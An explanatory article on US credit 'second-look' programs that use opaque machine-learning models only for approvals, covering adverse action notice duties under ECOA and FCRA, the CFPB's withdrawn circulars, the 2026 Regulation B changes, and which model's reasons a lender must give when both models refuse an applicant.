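# Using Unexplainable AI Only for Approvals: Credit Second-Look Programs, Explanation Duties and Oversight

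## What does it mean to use an opaque model only for approvals?

In an approvals-only design, a predictive model can turn a refusal into an approval but never an approval into a refusal. In US consumer lending, this is usually a "second look". The lender scores every applicant with a conventional model, then runs a more complex model on those the first model rejected and approves any who now score well enough.

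Part of the appeal is legal. A US lender that refuses credit, or changes it unfavorably, takes an "adverse action" and must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the specific principal reasons. It owes no such statement when it grants credit as requested. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notices make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination. Lenders find the reasons hard to produce with some complex models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, wrote in *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models* that uncertainty about how AI fits the existing rules may be slowing its adoption in credit decisions, and named the notice requirement as one important issue.

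### How a score becomes a decision

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to default, or fail to repay. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes how developers build a scoring model. It is a chapter of the credit card examination manual from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises banks, and its text dates from March 2007. The developer takes a sample of past accounts and applicants, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad accounts and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad. Banks define "bad" differently, but for low-risk customers it normally includes accounts that are 90 days or more overdue and accounts that the bank has written off. The developer then assigns points to characteristics such as current debt or time with an employer, and an applicant's score is the sum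 of their points.

Many conventional models use logistic regression, which has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a fixed weight. Because the terms are added together, anyone who has the weights can work out how much each fact raised or lowered an applicant's estimated risk.

The lender still has to choose a cutoff, the score below which it will not extend credit. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the nonprofit research center FinRegLab developed in discussions with large banks, gives the example of a lender that automatically approves applicants who score 700 or above, rejects those below 600, and looks more closely at those in between. Setting the cutoff is a business decision. Suppose a lender earns $100 on every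 loan that is repaid and loses $900 on every default. It breaks even when 10 of every 100 borrowers default, since 90 × $100 equals 10 × $900, so it would set its cutoff near that level of risk. A more lenient cutoff would bring in more customers and more losses.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Any cutoff produces some wrong approvals, where the borrower cannot repay, and some wrong refusals, where the applicant would have repaid. If 100 applicants each have a 12 percent chance of default, the lender in the example refuses them all, making about 88 wrong refusals to avoid about 12 wrong approvals. By the lender's own figures, this is the right decision, because lending to the whole group would have lost it $2,000.

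When a lender mistakenly approves a borrower who cannot repay, the missed payments eventually appear in its records. An applicant whom the lender wrongly turns away leaves no repayment record, so the lender seldom learns of the mistake. That applicant does receive a notice, however, and can use it to challenge an error, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. A borrower approved for an unaffordable loan receives no statement of reasons.

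Moving a given model's cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. A more accurate model can reduce both, which is why machine learning attracts lenders. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the relationships from data instead of having a developer specify them.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque if its user cannot trace its individual decisions to specific reasons accurately enough to state them. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes opacity caused by corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the characteristics and scale of machine learning itself. Secrecy is a practical problem for a bank that buys its model, since some vendors disclose little about their products. The third kind of opacity remains even when the lender wrote the code and can inspect every number in the model.

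The opacity arises because the model does not simply add a fixed number of points for each fact about an applicant. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent missed payment on a credit card, which may be a much weaker sign of trouble if the consumer rarely uses the card than if they use it often. A machine learning model can contain a great many such dependencies, so the effect of one fact varies with the applicant's other facts. Some models also generate "latent features", intermediate quantities that appear neither in the input data nor in the final prediction.

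A model's size adds to its opacity. FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) reports that a logistic regression has up to about 100 parameters, while a neural network with hundreds of internal nodes may have tens of thousands. One auto lender in the same study went from 23 input features to more than 2,000 when it adopted machine learning.

Opacity is a matter of degree. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings, and explainable if a person can understand why it produced a given output. Supervisors who ask whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". Many lenders rely on post hoc explanations, which are separate calculations that estimate which inputs drove an output, but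 these estimates can misrepresent how the model works. FinRegLab points out that even a conventional model, such as a logistic regression with dozens of variables, may be as hard to explain as a neural network designed to be transparent. Whether a model counts as opaque therefore depends partly on the lender's tools for explaining it and on how accurate the stated reasons have to be.

### The two-model sequence

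Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants. Its primary model, which is conventional and explainable, scores all of them, and the lender approves the 7,400 who reach the cutoff. The second-look model scores only the other 2,600, who form the rejected pool. The lender approves the 860 who reach its cutoff for that model and refuses the remaining 1,740.

| Step | Applicants scored | Approved | Rejected |
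|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model | 10,000 | 7,400 | 2,600 |
| Second-look model | 2,600 | 860 | 1,740 |
| Final result | 10,000 | 8,260 | 1,740 |

The second look raises the approval rate from 74 percent to 82.6 percent and cuts refusals by about a third. Roughly one approved borrower in ten has a loan because of the second-look model.

If a lender replaced the primary model outright, some people whom the old model rejected would pass, and some whom it approved would fail. Some banks run a swap-set analysis of both groups before such a change. The approvals-only design can only turn refusals into approvals. It can correct wrong refusals among the 2,600 and add wrong approvals among the 860, but it cannot remove wrong approvals that the primary model has already made among the 7,400.

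Lenders used two scores together long before the current interest in machine learning. The FDIC manual describes a "dual-scoring matrix", in which a bank accepts applicants who pass both cutoffs, rejects those who fail both, and has to decide about a gray area of those who pass only one. The bank can use that gray area to approve more people or to exclude hidden bad risks, provided it tracks losses for each combination of scores. A second-look lender approves everyone in the gray area, since a pass on either model is enough. It also has no second score for anyone who passed the first model.

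A second look need not involve an opaque model. In December 2019, five federal financial regulators (the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC) issued a joint statement that used the term for programs that apply alternative data only to applicants who would otherwise be denied credit. Alternative data means information that credit files do not usually contain, such as the income and spending in a bank account. The agencies thought that lenders could generally explain their use of such account data to borrowers. They wrote that second-look programs "may improve credit opportunities" and must still comply with consumer protection law. A lender can use either an explainable model with new data or an opaque model with ordinary credit data for the second look, but only the opaque model raises the problem that the lender cannot state the reasons for a decision.

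### Why lenders choose the design

FinRegLab's case for second-look programs is mainly that they give a bank a fairly constrained way to pilot an innovative model. The programs extend credit to consumers who would otherwise go without, and the bank does not use the new model to make negative decisions. This lowers the risk of unexpected harm, complaints and criticism while the bank learns how the model performs on real applicants. FinRegLab does not quantify any of these advantages. Citibank, Fifth Third Bank, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony took part in the discussions behind the framework, so it reflects an industry perspective.

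The example illustrates the argument about complaints. If the bank replaced its primary model, some of the 7,400 applicants whom the old model would have approved would be refused, and the bank would have to justify each of those refusals with reasons drawn from the new model. Under the second look, nobody loses an approval. The 860 get a loan, and the 1,740 are refused, as they would have been anyway.

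FinRegLab also describes what the bank gives up. If the second model is more accurate, the bank is not applying it to most applicants, and so cannot use it to screen out people who are unlikely to repay. Banks also generally do not use second-look models to price loans more accurately. FinRegLab therefore suggests that a bank plan from the start how it will monitor the model and when it will consider giving it a larger role. A bank that follows this advice may treat the approvals-only restriction as temporary, in which case it protects applicants only while it lasts.

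### The case of credit-line increases

Credit card lenders use models in a similar one-sided way when they raise a customer's limit. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025) reports that US card companies frequently use machine learning to raise limits proactively. *More Credit, More Debt* (2026), a follow-up note by the same economists, uses regulatory data covering more than 70 percent of the US card market. It reports that about 12 percent of cards receive an increase each year, which adds about $160 billion of available credit, and that banks initiate about 80 percent of the increases.

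FinRegLab observed in 2021 that concerns about transparency "may be somewhat reduced" for upward adjustments to credit limits, because lenders often make them voluntarily and need not report them as adverse actions. This is the same reasoning as for the second look, applied on a much larger scale. However, cutting a limit can trigger the duty to give reasons, even if the lender uses the same monitoring system for increases and cuts.

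The comparison has limits. A bank can watch how a cardholder spends and repays before it offers more credit, but it has no such record for most rejected applicants. The decision to raise a limit also depends on more than the risk of default. Bord and colleagues found that almost 4 percent of customers who carry a balance from month to month receive a bank-initiated increase in a given quarter, compared with 2 percent of those who always pay in full. Customers who carry balances account for most of the profit on credit cards. After an increase, balances grow by about 30 percent of the added limit. The UK now prohibits increases for borrowers in persistent debt, and Canada requires the customer's consent to any increase.

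### Three claims inside the argument

People who defend the approvals-only design tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The usual view is that approvals need no explanation. Zest AI, a company that sells credit models, writes in *So, you've made a credit decision… Can you explain it?* that explainability is crucial when the decision is "a 'no' instead of a 'yes.'" This could mean that the law doesn't entitle approved applicants to a statement of reasons, or it could mean, much more broadly, that nobody needs to know why the model approved someone. But a bank's risk managers, its examiners and the investors who buy its loans all have their own uses for an explanation, even when the applicant isn't owed one.

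Using an opaque model only for approvals can also mean that the model makes no refusals. In the example, the primary model had rejected all 2,600 people before the second-look model scored any of them, and without the second model none of them would get a loan. But when the second model is used, its score separates the 860 who are approved from the 1,740 who are not. One can describe the 1,740 as people whom the primary model refused or as people who failed two tests, and the choice affects which reasons the lender ought to give them.

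The remaining claim is that wrong approvals are harmless, or at least that no rule covers them. These are separate claims, because a wrong approval might hurt the borrower without breaking any law, or it might break a rule unrelated to adverse action notices. If one of the 860 cannot repay a loan that was made because of the opaque model's score, the lender loses money and the borrower has a debt and a damaged credit record.

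## When must a US lender explain a credit decision?

A US lender must give reasons whenever it takes adverse action, and the legal definition of that term covers some decisions that a lender might record as approvals. The duty comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending and has required lenders to give reasons since Congress amended it in 1976. The CFPB implements ECOA through Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires people who use credit reports to give separate notices.

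### What counts as adverse action

The U.S. Code (2011) defines adverse action as refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of credit that a customer already has, or declining to lend "in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested". Regulation B, as the CFPB publishes it, turns this into a more detailed list. A lender takes adverse action if it:

- refuses to grant substantially the amount or terms requested, unless it makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it
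- closes an account or changes its terms unfavorably, without doing the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class
- refuses an increase in available credit that the customer applied for.

A lender owes no ECOA notice if the customer expressly agreed to a change in the account's terms, if the lender acts because the account is inactive or currently overdue, if the law forbids the loan, or if the lender does not offer that type of credit. Declining a card payment, for example because the purchase would exceed the card's limit, is not usually adverse action either.

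The customer must also have applied for credit, but an inquiry can count as an application. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, it does so if the lender evaluates the consumer's information, decides to decline, and tells the consumer. A lender that has told a consumer no therefore cannot avoid the notice by calling its first model a preliminary check.

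Granting credit as requested is not adverse action, whichever model recommended it. In the example of 10,000 applicants, the lender must give reasons to the 1,740 it finally refuses, but not to the 7,400 the primary model approves or to any of the 860 second-look borrowers who get what they asked for. It must still notify approved applicants, though sending the card or the money is enough.

### What the notice must contain

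The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of the CFPB's Regulation B that governs notices, normally requires a consumer's adverse action notice to be in writing. The notice must identify the lender and the federal agency responsible for its compliance, describe ECOA's ban on discrimination, and either state the specific reasons for the decision or explain how to get them. If the notice doesn't state the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the whole notice orally. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

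The reasons must be specific and principal. A lender may not just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

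The commentary offers two methods of picking the reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant receives these points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
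|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 40 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 50 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Time with employer | 25 | 35 | 10 | 40 | 15 |

If the lender gives two reasons, it would cite card balances and length of credit history under the first method, and missed payments and card balances under the second. Both answers comply, so even with a fully explainable model, the "principal reasons" depend partly on the comparison the lender chooses.

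Both methods rely on each factor having its own points, which may not be true of an opaque model. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of these two, but a lender that cannot run either one has no obvious way to check whether its results are similar.

The lender has to identify the factors that counted against the applicant, but does not have to describe how or why they did, or explain the model. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding "too short", and can give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repayment.

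FCRA adds requirements if the lender relied on a credit report. Its definition of adverse action includes ECOA's, as Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* explains. The U.S. Code requires the lender to notify the consumer and disclose any credit score it used. The lender must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. This list does not satisfy ECOA, because a factor that lowered someone's score at a credit bureau may not be the reason this lender refused the loan.

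### Why the law requires reasons

Congress expected the notices to deter discrimination. The Senate committee argued that lenders who know they must explain a decision will be less willing to discriminate, and its report on the 1976 amendments called the requirement "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation" (quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook).

Reasons also let applicants point out wrong or incomplete information that the lender relied on and ask it to reconsider. They inform applicants whose records are accurate, too. The Senate report gave the examples of a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and an already over-extended budget, some of which an applicant can do something about. The committee also hoped for more competition between lenders. The report is evidence of what Congress wanted, but it does not establish that notices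 achieve it.

These purposes all concern people who did not get the credit they wanted, and they apply unevenly to approvals. An approved applicant whose file contains a mistake in their favor, such as someone else's income, is not prompted to correct it and may end up with a loan they cannot afford. Notices also may not deter a lender from discriminating when it chooses which rejected applicants to approve on a second look, because a notice to one refused applicant does not reveal that the lender approved someone else with a similar record.

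### Approvals that still trigger a notice

"Approval" is not a category that settles the matter under either statute. The table shows the position for consumer accounts in good standing.

| Lender's decision | ECOA reasons? | Other notice |
|---|---|---|
| Grants the amount and terms requested | No | Possibly an FCRA pricing notice |
| Offers less, or other terms, and the applicant accepts | No | Possibly an FCRA pricing notice |
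| Offers less, or other terms, and the applicant does not accept | Yes | FCRA notice if the lender used a credit report |
| Cuts one customer's credit limit | Yes | FCRA notice if the lender used a credit report |
| Refuses an increase the customer applied for | Yes | FCRA notice if the lender used a credit report |
| Decides not to offer an increase nobody applied for | No | None under these rules |

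**Smaller amounts and counteroffers.** If an applicant asks for $10,000 and the lender offers $6,000, the lender has made a counteroffer, which Consumer Compliance Outlook warns lenders not to treat as an approval. The lender must send its terms within 30 days of receiving the completed application. If the applicant does not accept or use the credit within 90 days of that notice, the lender must send a second notice with the reasons for its adverse action. A lender that includes those reasons with the counteroffer does not have to send the second notice. An offer of $9,700 is harder to classify, because neither Regulation B nor its commentary sets a percentage for what counts as "substantially the amount" requested.

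If the lender in the example offers 300 of its 860 second-look borrowers less than they requested, and 60 do not take the offer, it must give those 60 its reasons. If it uses the combined letter, it needs reasons for all 300 before it knows who will accept. If the opaque model set the smaller amount, the lender may have to explain the model's output, even though it uses the model only to find applicants to approve. It avoids having to explain the model if it grants every successful applicant the amount and terms requested, or if an explainable rule sets the amount.

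**Approval at a worse price.** ECOA treats price the same way as amount. If an applicant requests a loan at 9 percent and the lender offers 14 percent, the lender must give reasons unless the applicant accepts the offer. An applicant who never asked for a particular rate will find it harder to argue that the lender refused one.

FCRA partly fills this gap with the risk-based pricing notice. In general, a lender must send this notice if, because of a credit report, it grants credit on materially less favorable terms than a substantial proportion of its other customers receive. Mastercard's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* page reproduces part of the official summary of this duty. The notice tells borrowers that the report affected the price, so that they can check the report for errors, but it doesn't state the lender's specific reasons. Second-look borrowers are obvious candidates for the notice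 because the primary model has already classed them as higher risks. Lenders that use credit scores for home loans must also disclose scores and related information to applicants, whether or not they refuse the loan.

Lowering one customer's credit limit is adverse action even though the account stays open. Closing only the accounts with low limits is also adverse action, and the CFPB's commentary gives limits under $400 as an example. The exception for overdue accounts covers only customers who are behind now. If the lender acts on a past delinquency after the customer has caught up, it generally has to give reasons. A model that can both raise and lower limits is therefore outside the approvals-only design.

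A US lender must give reasons when it refuses a customer's request for a higher credit limit. It does not have to notify customers it passes over when it raises other people's limits on its own initiative, because they have not applied for anything. US banks initiate about 80 percent of card-limit increases themselves, so they make most of these choices without any duty to explain why some customers missed out.

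If an intermediary sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts an offer from one of them, the others don't have to send notices. Suppose a car dealer sends a buyer's application to three lenders, two refuse, and the third approves the buyer with an opaque model. If the buyer accepts that offer, the first two lenders don't have to explain their refusals. If the buyer accepts no offer, each lender that took adverse action must send a notice. A company that influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan may also count as a creditor, so a bank and its technology partner can both have duties.

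### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

The CFPB first addressed AI and notices at length in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*. Staff wrote that the rules had "built-in flexibility", because a lender need not explain how a factor affected the decision and may list reasons that are not on the official sample forms. They said this flexibility was useful where "the variables and key reasons are known", which is not true of every opaque model. They also listed unsettled questions, including whether the 1982 methods for selecting reasons suit AI models and how accurate post hoc explanations are for deep learning. Lenders could apply to test new approaches under CFPB policies that offered a legal safe harbor.

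The CFPB later put a disclaimer at the top of the post, calling it an "incomplete description" of the requirements. The agency added that lenders may not use technology that prevents them from giving accurate reasons for adverse actions, and it referred readers to a 2022 circular.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying their reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB concluded that these lenders must still provide the reasons, and may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from doing so. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The footnote was probably the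 most demanding part of the circular for lenders that use opaque models to refuse credit, because it meant that buying explanation software was not enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* addressed vague reasons in September 2023. Lenders could not simply tick the nearest entry on the sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought the profession predicted future income. A lender that cut a credit line because of where a customer shopped would likely have to give details such as the type of establishment, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines after customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

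### The withdrawal of both circulars

Neither Circular 2022-03 nor Circular 2023-03 is in effect. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on May 12, 2025, and its Federal Register notice (2025) lists both circulars, along with a 2022 advisory opinion on how ECOA applies to existing accounts. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page gives the same date for all three.

The CFPB gave three reasons for the mass withdrawal. It now issued guidance only where guidance was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It also needed less guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement, much of which overlapped with other agencies' work. Finally, it did not think that anyone's reliance on non-binding documents justified keeping them. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the CFPB planned to review each document and might reissue some.

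In the notice, the CFPB did not specifically criticize either circular on adverse action notices. It did write that much of its past guidance had departed from the statutes, and it criticized one opinion, on fees for account information, in some detail. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, therefore goes slightly too far when it argues in *Consumer Financial Protection Act* (2025) that the CFPB did not question the content of any withdrawn document in the notice.

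The withdrawal mainly affects enforcement. The CFPB said that it would not rely on the guidance during its review and would not prioritize action against companies that failed to follow it. Lenders have also lost the worked examples and the clear warning about validating post hoc explanations. But other agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still enforce ECOA, and NCLC (2025) advises that the withdrawn documents remain useful in litigation. A court may find their reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

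ECOA still requires lenders to give reasons, Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific, and its commentary requires them to be accurate. None of these provisions has an exception for complex models. The circulars did not create these duties. As America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) observes, the documents never carried the weight of law, and the CFPB had written in the 2023 circular that its circulars imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. A lender that refuses credit using an opaque model and cannot find out why the model refused is therefore in much the same legal position as before, though the CFPB is less likely to pursue it.

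### Did the circulars cover a model that only approves?

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB prohibited lenders from using algorithms that obscure the reasons for "denying credit or taking other adverse actions" if the lenders could not give those reasons. In 2023 it addressed whether lenders could rely on a checklist for adverse actions. It did not discuss second-look programs or models used only for approvals in either circular. Approving someone on the terms they requested is not an adverse action, so neither circular's answer applies when an opaque model makes that decision.

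The CFPB also used broader language, writing that the notice requirements "apply equally to all credit decisions, regardless of the technology used to make them". In context, this means that the choice of technology does not excuse a lender from a notice it would otherwise owe, although read alone it might seem to include approvals. The CFPB also wrote that lenders using complex algorithms "in any aspect of their credit decisions" must still disclose the principal reasons for an adverse action. This is a harder problem for second-look lenders, because a model that approves 860 people is an aspect of how the lender decided about the other 1,740. The circular does not settle whether the notices to those 1,740 must include reasons from that model. That depends on the commentary about scoring systems with two components, which is still in force.

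The legal case for an approvals-only model has always depended on the definition of adverse action, and no CFPB circular ever endorsed or prohibited the design. Withdrawing the circulars therefore did little to change its legal status. If anything, the withdrawal weakened one reason to use such a model, since a lender that uses an opaque model for refusals now has less to fear from the CFPB.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

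On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. Most important for credit models, Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate-impact liability, which applies when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender did not intend it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule removed the "effects test" for such claims and states that ECOA does not provide for them.

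Suppose the rejected pool of 2,600 contains 1,300 people from each of two racial groups, and the second-look model approves 560 from one group and 300 from the other. Under the old commentary, this difference could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless the model served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means that were less disparate in their impact. Someone suing under ECOA would have to show intentional discrimination under the new text. A neutral factor would count as intentional discrimination only if it worked as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it with the intention to discriminate. This will be especially hard to prove if nobody can determine which factors drove the model's scores.

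The CFPB's main argument was that Regulation B had to match the statute's wording. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and then adopted the rule as proposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) points out that the effects test had been in the regulation since 1977, that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed it, and that Congress had amended ECOA several times without removing it. NCLC also relies on the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court reasoned that an antidiscrimination law covers such claims if its text refers to the consequences of actions and allowing them fits the law's purpose.

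The dispute is largely about whether ECOA's text allows disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court relied partly on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" when it allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act. ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but has no equivalent phrase, which supports the CFPB's view that it does not allow them. ECOA's legislative history supports the other side. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB.

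In *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, the Alliance, a civil rights group, has asked the federal district court in Washington, DC, to vacate the rule. It argues that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, that the 32-day comment period was too short, and that the acting director lacked authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not seek temporary relief, so the suit did not stop the rule from taking effect in July. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for home loans and under some state laws for other credit.

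The rule did not change the notice duties. NCLC lists adverse action notices among the provisions that the CFPB left unchanged, and the commentary on notices is the same after July 2026 as before. However, the rule deleted a sentence from the commentary on definitions warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the effects test. An applicant refused credit based on a model still receives the factors that counted against them, but can no longer rely on Regulation B to challenge a factor solely because of its effect on a protected group.

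A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026 dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so regulators will learn less from denials. The businesses keep their right to be told the reasons under the notice rules.

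## Whose reasons go on the notice when both models say no?

A second look reduces refusals but does not end them. In the running example, 1,740 of the 10,000 applicants fail both the primary model and the second-look model, and the lender owes each of them specific reasons. Those reasons could come from either model, and lenders disagree about which set to use.

If the primary model's reasons are enough, the lender can use an opaque second model without ever explaining one of its scores. If the notice must include the second model's reasons, the lender needs accurate explanations for 1,740 opaque scores, and confining the model to approvals does little to reduce its explanation work.

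### What lenders do now

According to FinRegLab, many lenders leave the second-look model out of their notices, reasoning that the primary model made the negative decision and the second is irrelevant to it. Other lenders give the reasons the applicant did not pass the second model, which they consider more logical once they have run it. FinRegLab does not report how many lenders take each approach.

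A lender could also build a combined system that measures how much each factor mattered across both models. FinRegLab reports that lenders rarely do this because such systems are complicated to calibrate. One likely difficulty is the lack of a common unit. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that an explanation that highlights a few features needs a shared scale for comparing them. With two models, the lender might have to compare 40 points lost on a scorecard with five percentage points added to an estimated chance of default.

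### Did the second-look model take part in the refusal?

Lenders that give only the primary model's reasons can cite a familiar practice in support. A lender may reject everyone with a recent bankruptcy before its underwriting model scores them. The notice then lists the bankruptcy and omits the model's criteria, which, in FinRegLab's words, "would not have changed the outcome".

The comparison with a bankruptcy screen fails because an applicant must pass both the screen and the underwriting model, whereas passing either model is enough in a second-look program.

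| Applicant | Screen, then underwriting model | Primary model, then second-look model |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass both stages | Approved | Approved |
| Would pass only the first stage | Refused | Approved |
| Would pass only the second stage | Refused | Approved |
| Would fail both stages | Refused | Refused |

Once the screen has turned someone away, a good score from the underwriting model would not help them. The 1,740, however, were refused only because both the underwriting model and the second-look model turned them down. A good score from either would have led to approval, as a good second-look score did for the 860.

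A similar problem can arise inside a single model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method, which the paper examines, splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to card use. A notice with two reasons would therefore list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the card use was misreported, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

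Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad, so when both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing. A bankruptcy screen followed by a model works this way, while a second-look refusal works like the joint effect of credit history and card use. The paper concludes that the aim of helping applicants find important errors is a reason not to divide joint effects, but it does not propose another method. It considers only denials by one model, so applying its example to two is an inference, but it suggests that a notice covering one failure can omit a problem whose correction would have reversed the decision.

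### What the commentary on combined systems requires

The closest rule is comment 9(b)(2)-7 in the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B. It covers lenders that combine credit scoring with a person's judgment. If such a lender refuses an application, its reasons "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed". The comment distinguishes three situations:

- If the lender refuses the applicant because of the score, the reasons must relate to the factors scored.
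- If the applicant passes the scoring stage and the lender then refuses after a judgmental review, the reasons must relate to the factors reviewed, even if the score also used them.
- If the score falls into a "gray band", where it leads to neither approval nor denial, and the lender refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both components.

The same approach applies if the judgmental review comes first. The CFPB's advice about four reasons applies to the combined total from both components.

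A lender that gives only the primary model's reasons would rely on the rule for people refused because of their score, but that rule covers cases where a failing score ends the review. In a second-look program, an applicant who fails the primary model goes on to another model. Every score below the primary cutoff is therefore in effect in the gray band, and the lender should take reasons from both models.

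The commentary gives less support to lenders that cite only the second model. It limits the reasons to the later stage when the applicant has passed the earlier one, but everyone a second-look lender refuses has failed the primary model. The combined notice, which lenders rarely use, therefore seems closest to the commentary.

This reading is uncertain because the comment deals with a score and a human review, not two scores. A lender could object that a gray band is a narrow range near the cutoff, not everything below it. It could also describe the two models as one credit scoring system. The lender would then have to follow the general rule for scoring systems and disclose every principal reason. That rule also seems to cover both models, but it does not settle which of their factors are "principal".

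No agency, court or legal analyst appears to have settled which model's reasons belong on the notice when both models reject an applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook discusses notices for decisions that use AI models and alternative data, but not for decisions that use two models in sequence. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) notes that the explanation depends on whether judgment, a model or a combination produced the decision, but focuses on decisions based on a single predicted probability of default. The CFPB's 2022 circular, since withdrawn, did not answer the question either.

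ECOA protects a creditor that follows an official interpretation in good faith, as stated at the start of the commentary reprinted by the Federal Reserve. Without an interpretation that covers two models, a lender can't be sure that either common practice qualifies for this protection.

### Applicants whom the second model never scores

The answer is clearer for applicants who do not reach the second model. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and so excludes 400 of the 2,600 from the second look. Comment 9(b)(2)-8 requires the lender to disclose the specific factor that caused an automatic denial, so the notices to those 400 people must cite the bankruptcy. They should not cite the second model's factors, because the reasons have to describe what the lender actually considered or scored.

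Some second-look programs need extra data, such as access to a bank account, which an applicant may decline to provide. Under the commentary, the lender can't cite an incomplete application as the reason for refusal if it already had enough information to make a credit decision. If it refuses because of the primary model's score, it should give the reasons for that score.

A lender therefore needs to record, for each refused applicant, whether it ran the second model. One standard paragraph for all refused applicants would be wrong for some of them.

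### One applicant, three possible notices

Suppose one of the 1,740 owes $9,000 on credit cards with combined limits of $10,000. The primary model scores this applicant at 570, below the cutoff of 600. The applicant loses 40 points for having higher balances than applicants who just passed, and would have scored 610 with balances like theirs.

The second-look model uses bank account data and estimates that the applicant has a 14 percent chance of default. The lender approves people at 10 percent or below. The applicant's pay arrives at irregular intervals. If the deposits had been regular and everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been 9 percent. We assume for now that the lender can establish this accurately, though it may not be able to if the model is opaque.

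The lender could cite high card balances, irregular deposits, or both.

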